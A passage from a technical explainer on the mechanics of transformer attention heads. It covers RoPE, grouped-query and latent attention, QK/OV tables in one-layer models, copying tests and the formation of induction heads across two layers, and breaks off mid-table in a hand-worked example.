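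Low rank also saves a lot of computation. Elhage and colleagues advise analysts to store the two thin factors and multiply them together only when necessary. For example, analysts can find the non-zero eigenvalues of $W_O W_V$ from $W_V W_O$, which has the same ones and is only 64 × 64. The saving grows when an analyst multiplies W_QK or W_OV by the embeddings to compare whole vocabularies.

### Holding the pattern fixed

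The output of a head is linear in the source vectors except that the attention pattern also depends on them. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs, one that records every head's attention pattern and a second that reuses those patterns instead of computing new ones. If the model has no MLP layers and the scale of each layer normalisation is also held at its recorded value, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

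MLP layers break this linearity for the model as a whole. For one head, though, the split remains exact. With the normalisation folded into the weights as before, and constants left aside,

$$h_i = \sum_{j\le i}\sum_c \frac{A_{ij}}{\sigma_j}\, W_{OV}\,\Delta_c(j).$$

There is one term for each pair of a source position and a part that wrote there. At "cabinet", a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small has 5 source positions × 67 parts = 335 terms. An analyst can rank them to see which earlier parts contributed most to what the head moved.

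Freezing the toy head's attention pattern can give wrong predictions when the input changes. Replacing "keys" with "key" gives −1.75 whether or not the pattern is frozen. But if we remove the subject mark, the frozen calculation still predicts 1.58, while the real head writes 0. The frozen calculation can explain what a head moved given where it attended, but not why it attended there.

To find out which circuit makes a head's output differ between two texts of equal length, one can run the model on both and combine the attention pattern from one with the values from the other. If swapping only the values reproduces the difference, it came through the OV circuit, and if swapping only the pattern reproduces it, it came through the QK circuit. When both matter, their separate effects may not add up to the total difference, because the head multiplies the pattern by the values.

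### One QK matrix for every distance

So far, position has entered through vectors in the stream. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$ and $\Delta = i - j$ for the distance,

$$(R_i W_Q x_i)^T (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T R_i^T R_j W_K\, x_j = x_i^T \left(W_Q^T R_\Delta^T W_K\right) x_j.$$

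The query and key rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the two tokens, so the head has a separate QK matrix for each distance. The rotation does not apply to values, so W_OV is unchanged. A key bias now affects the attention pattern, because the rotation makes its contribution to the score vary with distance.

The pairs turn at different speeds. In a head with 128 dimensions and the original base of 10,000, the fastest pair turns by one radian (57°) per token, and the slowest needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. Developers often raise the base for long texts, which slows most pairs. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) lists a base of 500,000 for Llama 3.1 and 1,000,000 for Qwen2.5.

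*What Survives the Reset* (2026) notes that a head whose query and key do not change from token to token can attend only by offset. If the head uses only the fastest-rotating pair and the key leads the query by one radian, the score at distance Δ is cos(Δ − 1). This is 0.54 for the current token, 1 for the previous one and 0.54 for the one before that, but it rises again to 0.96 at a distance of 7 and 0.9998 at 45. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) analyses scores of this form. In exact arithmetic the right offset can always score highest, but rounding limits the length over which it does so by a safe margin. Trained heads can combine many pairs, whose false peaks fall at different distances.

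Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for such heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They counted a head if its average attention at some fixed offset was at least 0.1 on 500 texts of 6,000 tokens each, and they concentrated on offsets from 0 to 4. Most of these heads kept at least half of their score on random tokens, and many scored higher than on real text. On average, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the squared size of either the queries or the keys before rotation. With both nearly constant, the score is approximately

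$$s(\Delta) \approx \sum_\ell a_\ell \cos(\theta_\ell \Delta + \varphi_\ell),$$

where $\theta_\ell$ is the speed of pair $\ell$. The strengths $a_\ell$ and phases $\varphi_\ell$ belong to the head and hardly vary with the text.

The weight matrices were not close to rank one. In layer 0 of Gemma and Llama, the near-constant queries and keys arose because all token embeddings share a common component, which W_Q and W_K pick out. Cheng and colleagues attribute the same effect in Qwen to large query and key biases. When they stopped six of the 64 pairs at a time from rotating, the damage was greatest for the fast pairs and least for the slow ones. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) similarly found that previous-token heads in a Llama model rely on fast pairs to distinguish direction. A head can pass the threshold of 0.1 with 90% of its attention elsewhere, so the finding covers many heads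 that attend only partly by offset.

Heads that search for content seem to depend on the slow pairs. Bayram hid a random passphrase in long passages from books and looked for heads that attended to the passphrase when the model had to repeat it. Zeroing the slowest 32 of the 128 dimensions in these heads cut recall from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. The effect went in the same direction in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, although its size varied with how many of the relevant heads Bayram had found.

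Bento measures this difference directly from the weights, by splitting the matrix for each distance into a fixed part and a positional part:

$$W_Q^T R_\Delta^T W_K = W_Q^T W_K + W_Q^T (R_\Delta^T - I) W_K.$$

The measure ρ averages the squared size of the second part, relative to the first, over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with low ρ tended to have high induction scores, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. That makes sense if induction heads match content at any distance. But ρ is only a rough filter. In Mistral-7B, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ, a group of about 300 of the model's 1,024 heads.

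In a RoPE model, plain W_Q^T W_K is the matrix for distance 0. It may be a fair approximation for a head that uses slowly rotating pairs at short range, but it does not show how a previous-token head works. It is safer to compute the matrix at the distances of interest and check that the resulting scores match those in the running model. Some models, including Qwen3, also normalise each query and key before rotating them, so the analyst has to record those scales as well.

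### Heads that share keys and values

A model that generates text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. To save space, grouped-query attention has several heads share one W_K and one W_V, but each head has its own W_Q and W_O. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads in each layer, so seven heads share each pair. Every head still has its own QK and OV circuits, and *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) analyses heads in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 on this basis. But the heads in a group read the same subspace of the source tokens, and any change to the shared W_K shifts all their attention patterns at once, each through a different W_Q, as *MetaSteer* (2026) points out.

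Sharing keys and values between query heads affects what an ablation removes. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, ablated heads one at a time until the models had lost 80% of their ability to continue repeated random tokens. Three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters needed 2 to 6 ablations, while the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion Pythia models, which don't share keys and values, needed 22 and 28. Venkatesh attributes the difference to sharing, because ablating one key-value head disrupts every query head that uses it. Sharing also makes the counts hard to compare, since six key-value heads in Qwen2.5-7B serve 42 query heads. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data and methods.

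Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compresses each source vector into one short vector $c_j = W_D x_j$, the latent, and computes every head's keys and values from it. Apart from a normalisation of the latent, whose scale the analyst can freeze, the circuits become

$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^T\, W_{UK}^h W_D, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h\, W_{UV}^h W_D,$$

where $W_{UK}^h$ and $W_{UV}^h$ expand the latent into keys and values for head $h$. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) gives a typical size of 512 numbers for the latent. All the heads in a layer therefore draw their content from the same 512 dimensions of the stream at most. During generation, the code folds $W_{UK}^h$ into the query matrix and $W_{UV}^h$ into the output matrix, so the model computes part of the framework's products itself.

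This folding would fail if RoPE acted on the content keys, because a different rotation for each distance would come between $W_Q^h$ and $W_{UK}^h$. As *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) explains, the design therefore puts position into a separate small key shared by all heads and adds a second term to the score. According to *NVFP4-MLA*, Kimi K3 keeps both terms but rotates neither. Each of its latent-attention heads therefore has one QK matrix for all distances.

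| Design | Matrix between $x_i$ and $x_j$ in the score | Matrix for what moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $W_Q^T W_K$ | $W_O W_V$ |
| RoPE | $W_Q^T R_\Delta^T W_K$ | $W_O W_V$ |
| RoPE with grouped queries | $(W_Q^h)^T R_\Delta^T W_K^{group}$ | $W_O^h W_V^{group}$ |
| Latent attention | $(W_Q^h)^T W_{UK}^h W_D + (W_{QR}^h)^T R_\Delta^T W_{KR}$ | $W_O^h W_{UV}^h W_D$ |

There is little evidence so far on how latent attention changes the circuits that models learn. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a model with 114 million parameters and 24 layers of eight heads, and found five induction heads, all in layer 12. They suggest that the shared latent causes induction heads to form in a single layer. But they did not train a matching model with ordinary attention, and the five heads had induction scores of only 0.19 to 0.25, measured on short children's stories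 instead of repeated random tokens. They also report that the latent discards position, though their results show that some information about it survives. A simple classifier placed a token in the right sixteenth of the text 22% of the time from the latent, compared with 37% from the full stream and about 6% by chance.

Several recent models select a subset of tokens before the softmax. Sebastian Raschka's online architecture gallery describes LongCat-2.5, in which a separate indexer picks 2,048 tokens and passes the selection on to a second attention layer. In such a model, an attention weight of zero may mean that the indexer didn't select the token, and W_QK won't show why.

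### When the pattern misleads

A head that has nothing to match and attends mostly to the first token appears in an attention plot as a bright column at that token, with very little elsewhere. The length of a weighted sum of value vectors can't exceed the weighted sum of their lengths, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this to show that attending to tokens with very short value vectors leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured five Gemma, Llama and Mistral models and found that the median length of the first token's value vector was between 0.05 and 0.30 times the typical length for that head.

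*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports a direct test on two models. Setting the first token's value vector to zero, only in heads that gave it more than 0.75 of their attention, left performance about the same or slightly better. However, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a heavily attended token with a large value vector can dominate the head's output at many positions.

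To check whether a bright column in the raw attention pattern shows where the head moves information, analysts usually plot the value-weighted pattern, $A_{ij}\lVert v_j\rVert$, as Elhage and colleagues do. Plotting $A_{ij}\lVert W_{OV} x_j\rVert$ is better because it measures what reaches the residual stream. Stretching some value dimensions in $W_V$ and shrinking the same ones in $W_O$ to compensate leaves the head's output unchanged. This can reorder the sources in the first plot but not in the second. If the bright column fades in either plot, the head was writing little to the stream from that position.

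Even a weighted pattern doesn't measure importance, because later parts may not read what the head wrote. It also doesn't show why the head attended where it did. Gradients, a common alternative, can miss this too. Elhage and colleagues note that when a head attends very confidently, its softmax is saturated and small changes to the key have almost no effect. Suppose the 3 in the toy head's W_Q were a 10. The weight on "keys" would be 0.9998, and a small change in its score would change the weight by only about 0.0002 times that amount. Judged by the gradient, the subject mark would hardly seem to matter, but removing it would cut the weight to 0.2.

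## Reading a one-layer model as paths from input token to output

In a model with one attention layer and no MLP layer, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens once the attention patterns and the normalisation are held fixed. An analyst can therefore multiply the weight matrices together to get tables whose rows and columns stand for tokens (words and word fragments). These tables are much easier to interpret than coordinates of the residual stream.

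### A model with no layers

A zero-layer model embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it:

$$\ell_i = W_U W_E\, t_i.$$

The logits are one column of the 50,000 × 50,000 product $W_U W_E$, and earlier tokens have no influence on them. Let $P(b|a)$ be the share of the time that token $b$ follows token $a$ in the training text. The average loss after $a$ is

$$-\sum_b P(b|a)\,\ln p(b|a),$$

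which is lowest when the model's probabilities $p$ equal the true frequencies $P$. The best logits are therefore $\ln P(b|a)$ plus any constant, because the softmax ignores a constant. If "is" follows "cabinet" 3% of the time and "are" 1%, the logit for "is" should be higher by ln 3, or 1.10. The model would make the same prediction for "The keys to the cabinet", where it is wrong.

The product W_U W_E can only approximate these statistics, because its rank is at most d_model (768 in GPT-2 small), far below the vocabulary size of about 50,000. Despite the name "unembedding", W_U does not undo W_E. If it did, the model would predict that every token repeats itself.

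### Multiplying out one attention layer

With one attention layer, the model is a product of three steps. In the tensor notation used for heads, with Id for the identity,

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E).$$

Multiplying this out gives

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right).$$

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term is a route from the input tokens to the logits. The direct path skips the attention layer, and each head adds one more path. Models with two attention layers also have paths through two heads. At a single position, the sum is

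$$\ell_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j.$$

With 12 heads, the logits at "cabinet" are a sum of 1 + 12 × 5 = 61 columns. Suppose one head gives "keys" a weight of 0.78, and attending fully to "keys" would add 2 to the logit for "are" and −0.5 to the logit for "is". The head's attention to "keys" then raises the logit for "are" by 0.78 × 2.5 = 1.95 relative to "is". The direct path raises the logit for "is" by 1.10 relative to "are", so if the other terms cancel, the logit for "are" is 0.85 higher and "are" is about 2.3 times as likely as "is".

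The direct path has the same form as the zero-layer model but no longer has to represent all the token-pair statistics. Elhage and colleagues found that it often represents pairs that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

Layer normalisation complicates this analysis only slightly. In the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, position enters only through the queries and keys, so the vector that the attention layer normalises depends on the token alone. The analyst can therefore normalise each column of W_E once and use the normalised columns in the head terms. The final normalisation scales all the terms at a position equally.

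### Rules from two tables

Each head has two vocabulary-sized tables:

$$\text{QK table} = W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E, \qquad \text{OV table} = W_U W_{OV}^h W_E.$$

In the QK table, the row is the current token, the column is an earlier (source) token, and the entry is the attention score between them before scaling. In the OV table, the column is the source token, the row is a possible next token, and the entry is the change in that token's logit if the head puts all its attention on the source.

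To read the QK and OV tables together, the analyst picks a source token, such as "keys". Its column in the QK table shows which current tokens attend to it most strongly, and its column in the OV table shows which next tokens it makes more likely. A large entry in each column gives a rule of the form "source … current → next", such as "keys … cabinet → are". Elhage and colleagues call these rules skip-trigrams because they involve three tokens with a gap after the first.

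Models that add position vectors to the stream need further tables. The score $(W_E t_i + p_i)^T W_{QK} (W_E t_j + p_j)$ expands into four parts, and only one of them compares two tokens. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) separates token and position in this way in the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path of small models with one layer and one head. Models with RoPE need one QK table for each distance. The token part of the QK table explains little about heads that depend mainly on position. Elhage and colleagues found a few of these, including one that attended to either the current or the previous token.

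Most of the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined used much of their capacity for copying. When a head attended to a token, it made that token more likely to be predicted next, and the QK table limited this to places where the token would plausibly fit. For example, one rule predicted "lambda" after a LaTeX backslash if "lambda" had already appeared in the text.

Many of the rules make sense only if one knows how the tokenizer splits text. It usually attaches a space to the start of a word, so " Ralph" with its space may be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in this case, attending from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predicting "alph". Another rule, "Israel … K → nes", makes sense once one remembers that Israel's parliament is called the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues recommend typing a puzzling rule into a search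 engine and looking at the suggested completions.

### Errors built into a single head

The head's effect on a next token is the attention weight, which depends on the source and current tokens, multiplied by the OV entry, which depends on the source and next tokens. Neither factor depends on both the current and next tokens. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay".

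Suppose the head gives "keep" a weight of 0.6 when the current token is "in" and 0.5 when it is "at". The rest of its attention goes to a token from which it writes nothing. To support both phrases, the OV entries from "keep" to "mind" and "bay" both have to be positive, say 4. The head then adds these amounts to the logits:

| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| "at" | 2.0 | 2.0 |

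So the head also supports "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Changing the OV entries changes both rows in the same proportion, so no choice of entries can favour both "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the tables but did not measure how much the errors raise the loss.

Other paths can correct these errors. If the direct path adds −2 to "bay" after "in" and −2 to "mind" after "at", the wrong continuations fall to 0.4 and 0, while the right ones stay at 2.4 and 2.0. These penalties also apply when "keep" is absent, but they do little harm to the predictions if "in bay" and "at mind" are rare anyway.

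A second head can remove the errors completely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes one-layer models trained on more clashing rules of this kind than they had heads. The models spread each rule over at least two heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) shows how two heads can handle many such rules with zero loss. In the "keep" example, the first head attends to the current token and always adds, say, 3 to "mind" after "in" and 3 to "bay" after "at". The second head attends to "keep" if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes −3, which cancels the first head's output.

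The forced error is therefore a limit on a single head, and finding it in a table does not prove that the whole model makes it. Searching for large entries could also miss this mechanism, because the prediction depends on whether "keep" is present even though the second head's OV column for "keep" is empty and the first head never attends to "keep". In trained models, the heads' roles were less clearly separated, and each head handled some of the rules.

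Some evidence suggests that larger models also spread behaviour across heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements for an attention layer of an 18-layer model, using 100,000 learned features. When each feature could use only one head's attention pattern, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy as one without this restriction.

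### Testing whether a head copies

Nobody can inspect every OV table by eye, so Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number for copying. They used eigenvalues. If $M$ is the OV table and

$$Mv = \lambda v$$

with $\lambda$ positive, then $v$ is a combination of tokens that raises the logits of that same combination. Usually $v$ has both positive and negative entries. It might have plural words on one side and singular words on the other, so that plural words make plural words more likely and singular words less likely.

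One common score is

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_k \text{Re}(\lambda_k)}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|},$$

where Re takes the real part, since some eigenvalues may be complex. It runs from −1 to 1. *An induction head in disguise*, a LessWrong post, applied this score to every head in a small model and found only one candidate for copying. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues and score close to 0. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues that were largely positive, and reading their tables gave the same impression.

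A head can pass this test without copying. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, and the OV table is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is 1, the highest possible. But the head promotes B whichever token it attends to. Attending to A, for example, lowers A's logit by 1 and raises B's by 2. This can happen because the two eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), point in nearly the same direction. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases but still treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, since positive eigenvalues would be unlikely to arise by chance.

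The diagonal of the OV table gives a more direct test, because it shows how each token affects its own logit. Here the entries are −1 and 4, so A lowers its own logit. The two tests are related because the sum of the diagonal, 3 in this example, always equals the sum of the eigenvalues. But a few very large entries can make the sum positive even when many others are negative, so counting the positive entries is better than looking only at the sum.

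A stricter test is how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. In the example, this is true of B but not A. A looser version counts a token as copied if its own logit is among the few it raises most, since variants with a capital letter or a leading space may rank higher.

None of these tests covers everything that might reasonably count as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. A head that makes "are" more likely after attending to "keys" copies the plural but might never make "keys" itself more likely. The eigenvalue test is more likely to detect this kind of copying than tests based on individual tokens.

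It also helps to subtract the average row of W_U from every row before running the eigenvalue or diagonal test. This changes all logits at a position by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same. Without this step, the scores partly reflect a shift that doesn't affect the predictions.

### Computing without building the tables

A single OV table with 2.5 billion entries takes up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. The low rank of W_QK and W_OV carries over to the tables, as *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) sets out, so there is no need to build them. The OV table is the product of

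$$L = W_U W_O \;\;(50{,}000 \times 64) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = W_V W_E \;\;(64 \times 50{,}000),$$

which together have 6.4 million entries and take up about 26 megabytes. The QK table splits in the same way into $(W_Q W_E)^T$ and $W_K W_E$. An analyst can get nearly everything from the two factors:

| Quantity | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| One entry | row of $L$ times column of $R$ |
| All effects of one source token | $L$ times one column of $R$ |
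| Diagonal | each row of $L$ times the matching column of $R$ |
| Non-zero eigenvalues | eigenvalues of $RL$, which is 64 × 64 |
| Size (Frobenius norm) | $\sqrt{\text{tr}\left(L^T L\, R R^T\right)}$ |

To find the largest entries in the whole table, one can compute a few hundred columns at a time and keep only the top values. To find the eigenvalues, one computes $RL = W_V (W_E W_U) W_O$. The product in brackets is only 768 × 768 and is the same for every head, so it needs computing only once.

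Singular values take one more step. *Spectral taxonomy of QK circuits in transformer models* shows it for W_QK, and it works for the tables too. Decompose the factors separately as $L = U_L S_L V_L^T$ and $R = U_R S_R V_R^T$. Then

$$LR = U_L \left(S_L V_L^T U_R S_R\right) V_R^T.$$

The outer matrices have orthonormal columns, so the nonzero singular values of the full product are just those of the 64 × 64 matrix in brackets. The Python interpretability library TransformerLens has a class, *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix*, that stores a product as two factors and efficiently computes its eigenvalues, norm and singular value decomposition.

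Swapping the factors preserves the non-zero eigenvalues but can change the norm and singular values. For instance, if $L$ is the column (1, 0) and $R$ is the row (0, 1), then $LR$ has norm 1 but $RL$ is 0. The software bug in the 2021 paper came from moving a factor from one end of a product to the other before taking the norm, so the result was not the quantity the diagram was meant to show. Comparing the fast result with the full product on small random matrices would catch such an error.

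### How much the tables explain

For a one-layer model of this size, the 12 QK tables, 12 OV tables and the direct path have 62.5 billion entries between them. The model has about 79 million weights, so the readable form is roughly 800 times as large. Many entries are also hard to interpret alone. A head may have a zero where one would expect a rule because another head already implements that rule. Entries in different rows of the QK table aren't comparable, just as attention scores at different destinations aren't, and Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to put the rows on a common scale.

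"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares a one-layer model to a giant linear regression, which seems to overstate the similarity a little. A coefficient in a linear regression has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, but the softmax in a one-layer model divides attention among the source tokens, so the presence of one token can nearly eliminate another's effect on the output.

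*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a trained model that relies on this competition. Its inputs are sequences of numbers ending in 0, in which exactly two of the earlier numbers are between 1 and 4. Each unordered pair has its own correct answer. One head attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other uses the reverse order. For a sequence containing 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3, which rules out a 2, so it supports the answers for 3–3, 3–4 and 3–1. The second head attends to 4, which rules out a 1, so it supports the answers for 4–4, 3–4 and 4–2. Only the answer for 3–4 gets support from both. An analyst who looked only at the first head's OV column for 3 would not see why it doesn't support the answer for 3–2.

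A stricter test of the decomposition is to use it in a mathematical proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* proves bounds on how well the small models it studies perform. Where the account of a model is incomplete, the proof has to assume the worst case, which weakens the bound.

Even a large entry may do nothing useful. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model with an MLP layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalisation. On the direct path from the token "IN", the largest entry supported "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. All the entries share the same 256 dimensions of the residual stream, so training can't set each one separately, and some become large by accident. Turner and colleagues call useless or harmful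 entries "interference weights".

The model could complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E" even though none of the three main paths ranked "E" first. The top token was " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP layer, but all three paths gave "E" a fairly high score, so its total score was the highest. An analyst who reads only the top token for each path would get this prediction wrong.

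To find the entries that matter, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each one changes the model's output probabilities on real text. For an entry $w$ on the direct path, their measure is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\, p\,(1-p)\right],$$

where $s$ is 1 if the source is the current token and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives the target token. An entry of 3 for a target with a probability of one in a million scores about 0.0000045 each time the source appears. An entry of 1 for a target with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, nearly 18,000 times as much. Sorting the entries for "IN" by this measure removed "utions" from the top and moved "E" up to second place, behind "T".

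Turner and colleagues also expanded the rest of the model, using learned features in place of MLP neurons, which gave 331 million entries. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01. But about half of a random sample of entries were at least slightly helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.4% of the entries, or about 8 million, which is more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters.

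## How heads in different layers combine to make an induction head

In a one-layer model, heads read only token embeddings and positions. Heads in a second layer can also read what the first-layer heads have written. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models use this mainly to build induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the first Harry Potter book, where "The Dursleys" is split into four tokens, ending in "leys". When the name comes up again and the text so far ends in "Durs", an induction head can attend to the earlier "leys" and raise its logit. The same rule applies to any pair of tokens, so it also works for names that never appeared in training.

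### Three ways for one head to feed another

Suppose that in "The keys to the cabinet are", a first-layer head has copied a plural mark from "keys" to "cabinet". In Q-composition, a second-layer head's W_Q reads the mark, which changes the head's query at "cabinet", and the head might then attend to other plural words. In K-composition, W_K reads the mark, which changes the key at "cabinet", and a head working at "are" can attend to "cabinet" because of the mark. In V-composition, W_V reads the mark, and a head that attends from "are" to "cabinet" for any reason copies the mark to "are".

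Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes only what it moves. In V-composition, the two heads act like a single "virtual" head that moves information in two steps. Induction heads depend on changes to the attention pattern, so the QK circuit is the place to look for them.

### Expanding the second layer's attention scores

Let $x_i = W_E t_i$ be the embedding at position $i$. After the first attention layer, the vector there is

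$$y_i = x_i + \sum_g \sum_{m \le i} A^g_{im}\, W_{OV}^g\, x_m,$$

where $g$ runs over the first-layer heads. A second-layer head scores positions $i$ and $j$ with $y_i^T W_{QK}\, y_j$, leaving aside the division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$. With only one first-layer head, multiplying this out gives four terms:

$$\begin{aligned} s_{ij} ={}& x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j \\ &+ \sum_m A^g_{im}\; x_m^T (W_{OV}^g)^T W_{QK}\, x_j \\ &+ \sum_n A^g_{jn}\; x_i^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^g\, x_n \\ &+ \sum_{m,n} A^g_{im} A^g_{jn}\; x_m^T (W_{OV}^g)^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^g\, x_n. \end{aligned}$$

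The first line compares the two tokens themselves, as in a one-layer model. The second is Q-composition, which compares what head $g$ moved to the destination with the source token. The third is K-composition, which compares the destination token with what $g$ moved to the source. The last line uses both kinds of composition. With 12 first-layer heads, each side of the comparison can come from the embedding or any of the heads, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 terms.

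Elhage and colleagues write each term as $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$, where $A_q$ describes how information moved between positions on the query side, $A_k$ does the same for the key side, and $W$ is the matrix that compares the results. Id again stands for information that stayed where it was.

Now let $g$ be a previous-token head, so that $A^g_{j,j-1} = 1$. The K-composition term becomes

$$x_i^T\, W_{QK} W_{OV}^g\, x_{j-1}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{Id} \otimes A^{-1} \otimes W,$$

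where $A^{-1}$ is the pattern that attends one position back (not an inverse). This term compares the destination token with the token *before* the source. If $W$ gives high scores to identical tokens, the head attends to whatever followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. In the Dursley example, the key at "leys" describes the token before it, so a query from the next occurrence of that token matches "leys".

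### Why one attention layer is not enough

A one-layer model has only the top line of the expansion. Given the sequences S A B C A and S C B A A, an induction head at the final A should predict B in the first and A in the second. But B is third and the final A is fifth in both sequences, and the key at B does not depend on the neighbouring token. A one-layer head therefore gives B the same score in both, whatever positional scheme the model uses. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly explains that B and the second A start out with no information in common.

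This leaves open whether many one-layer heads together could do the job. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that they can only if the model is large. For texts of $n$ tokens, a one-layer model with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision needs

$$h\,m\,p \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

for some constant $C$. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision that grows only like $\log n$.

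The proof uses a guessing game. Alice holds $k$ bits and Bob holds a number between 1 and $k$. Alice sends one message, after which Bob must name the bit at his number. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. Suppose the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob's number is 3. Together the two inputs define the text

$$0\;1\;0\;0\;\,?\;1\;0\;1\;\,?$$

Alice's bits are at the even positions. Bob puts zeros at the odd positions, except for a question mark right before the bit he wants and another at the end. An induction head at the final question mark would output the token after the earlier question mark, which is 1, the bit Bob wants.

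At the final position, a one-layer head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and each weight depends only on one source token, its position and the final question mark. Alice can therefore compute her share of the average without knowing Bob's number. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her own values and the logarithm of their total weight, which together take about $Cmp$ bits. Bob adds his share and computes the answer. Winning the game requires a message of at least $k$ bits, so $Chmp$ must be at least $k$. This strategy fails with two layers, because the key at each of Alice's bits can depend on the token before it, which only Bob knows.

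The bound holds for any positional encoding and any function applied after attention, but it is weak at ordinary sizes. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has $hmp$ = 147,456, while the bound for 2,048 tokens is at most about 1,000. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) also points out that in such results, greater dimension or precision can make up for fewer heads, so they don't show that a given number of heads must fail at every width and precision. The theorem gives the rate at which the required size grows with the length of the text, but what happens in practice has to be tested on trained models.

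Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation with a small change to the architecture. They let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is learned for each head and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. One-layer models with these "smeared" keys showed a sharp improvement in their use of earlier text that ordinary one-layer models never showed. That fits the idea that what a one-layer model lacks is a key that contains the preceding token.

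### An induction head worked by hand

This example uses a vocabulary of four tokens, S, A, B and C, where S marks the start of the text. The residual stream has 12 dimensions, divided into three slots of four. Slot one holds the current token, slot two the previous token, and slot three the output. Each token has its own coordinate within a slot, so A is (0, 1, 0, 0). The text is S A B C A, and the model should predict B.

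The embedding fills slot one and leaves the other two empty. Head L0H0 is a previous-token head. Its attention depends only on position, and it puts all its weight one position back, except at S, where it can only attend to itself. With $I$ for the 4 × 4 identity, its other matrices are

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ I \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

so it copies slot one of the previous position into slot two of the current one. After layer 0, the stream contains these vectors:

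| Position | Token | Slot one | Slot two | Slot three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | A | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
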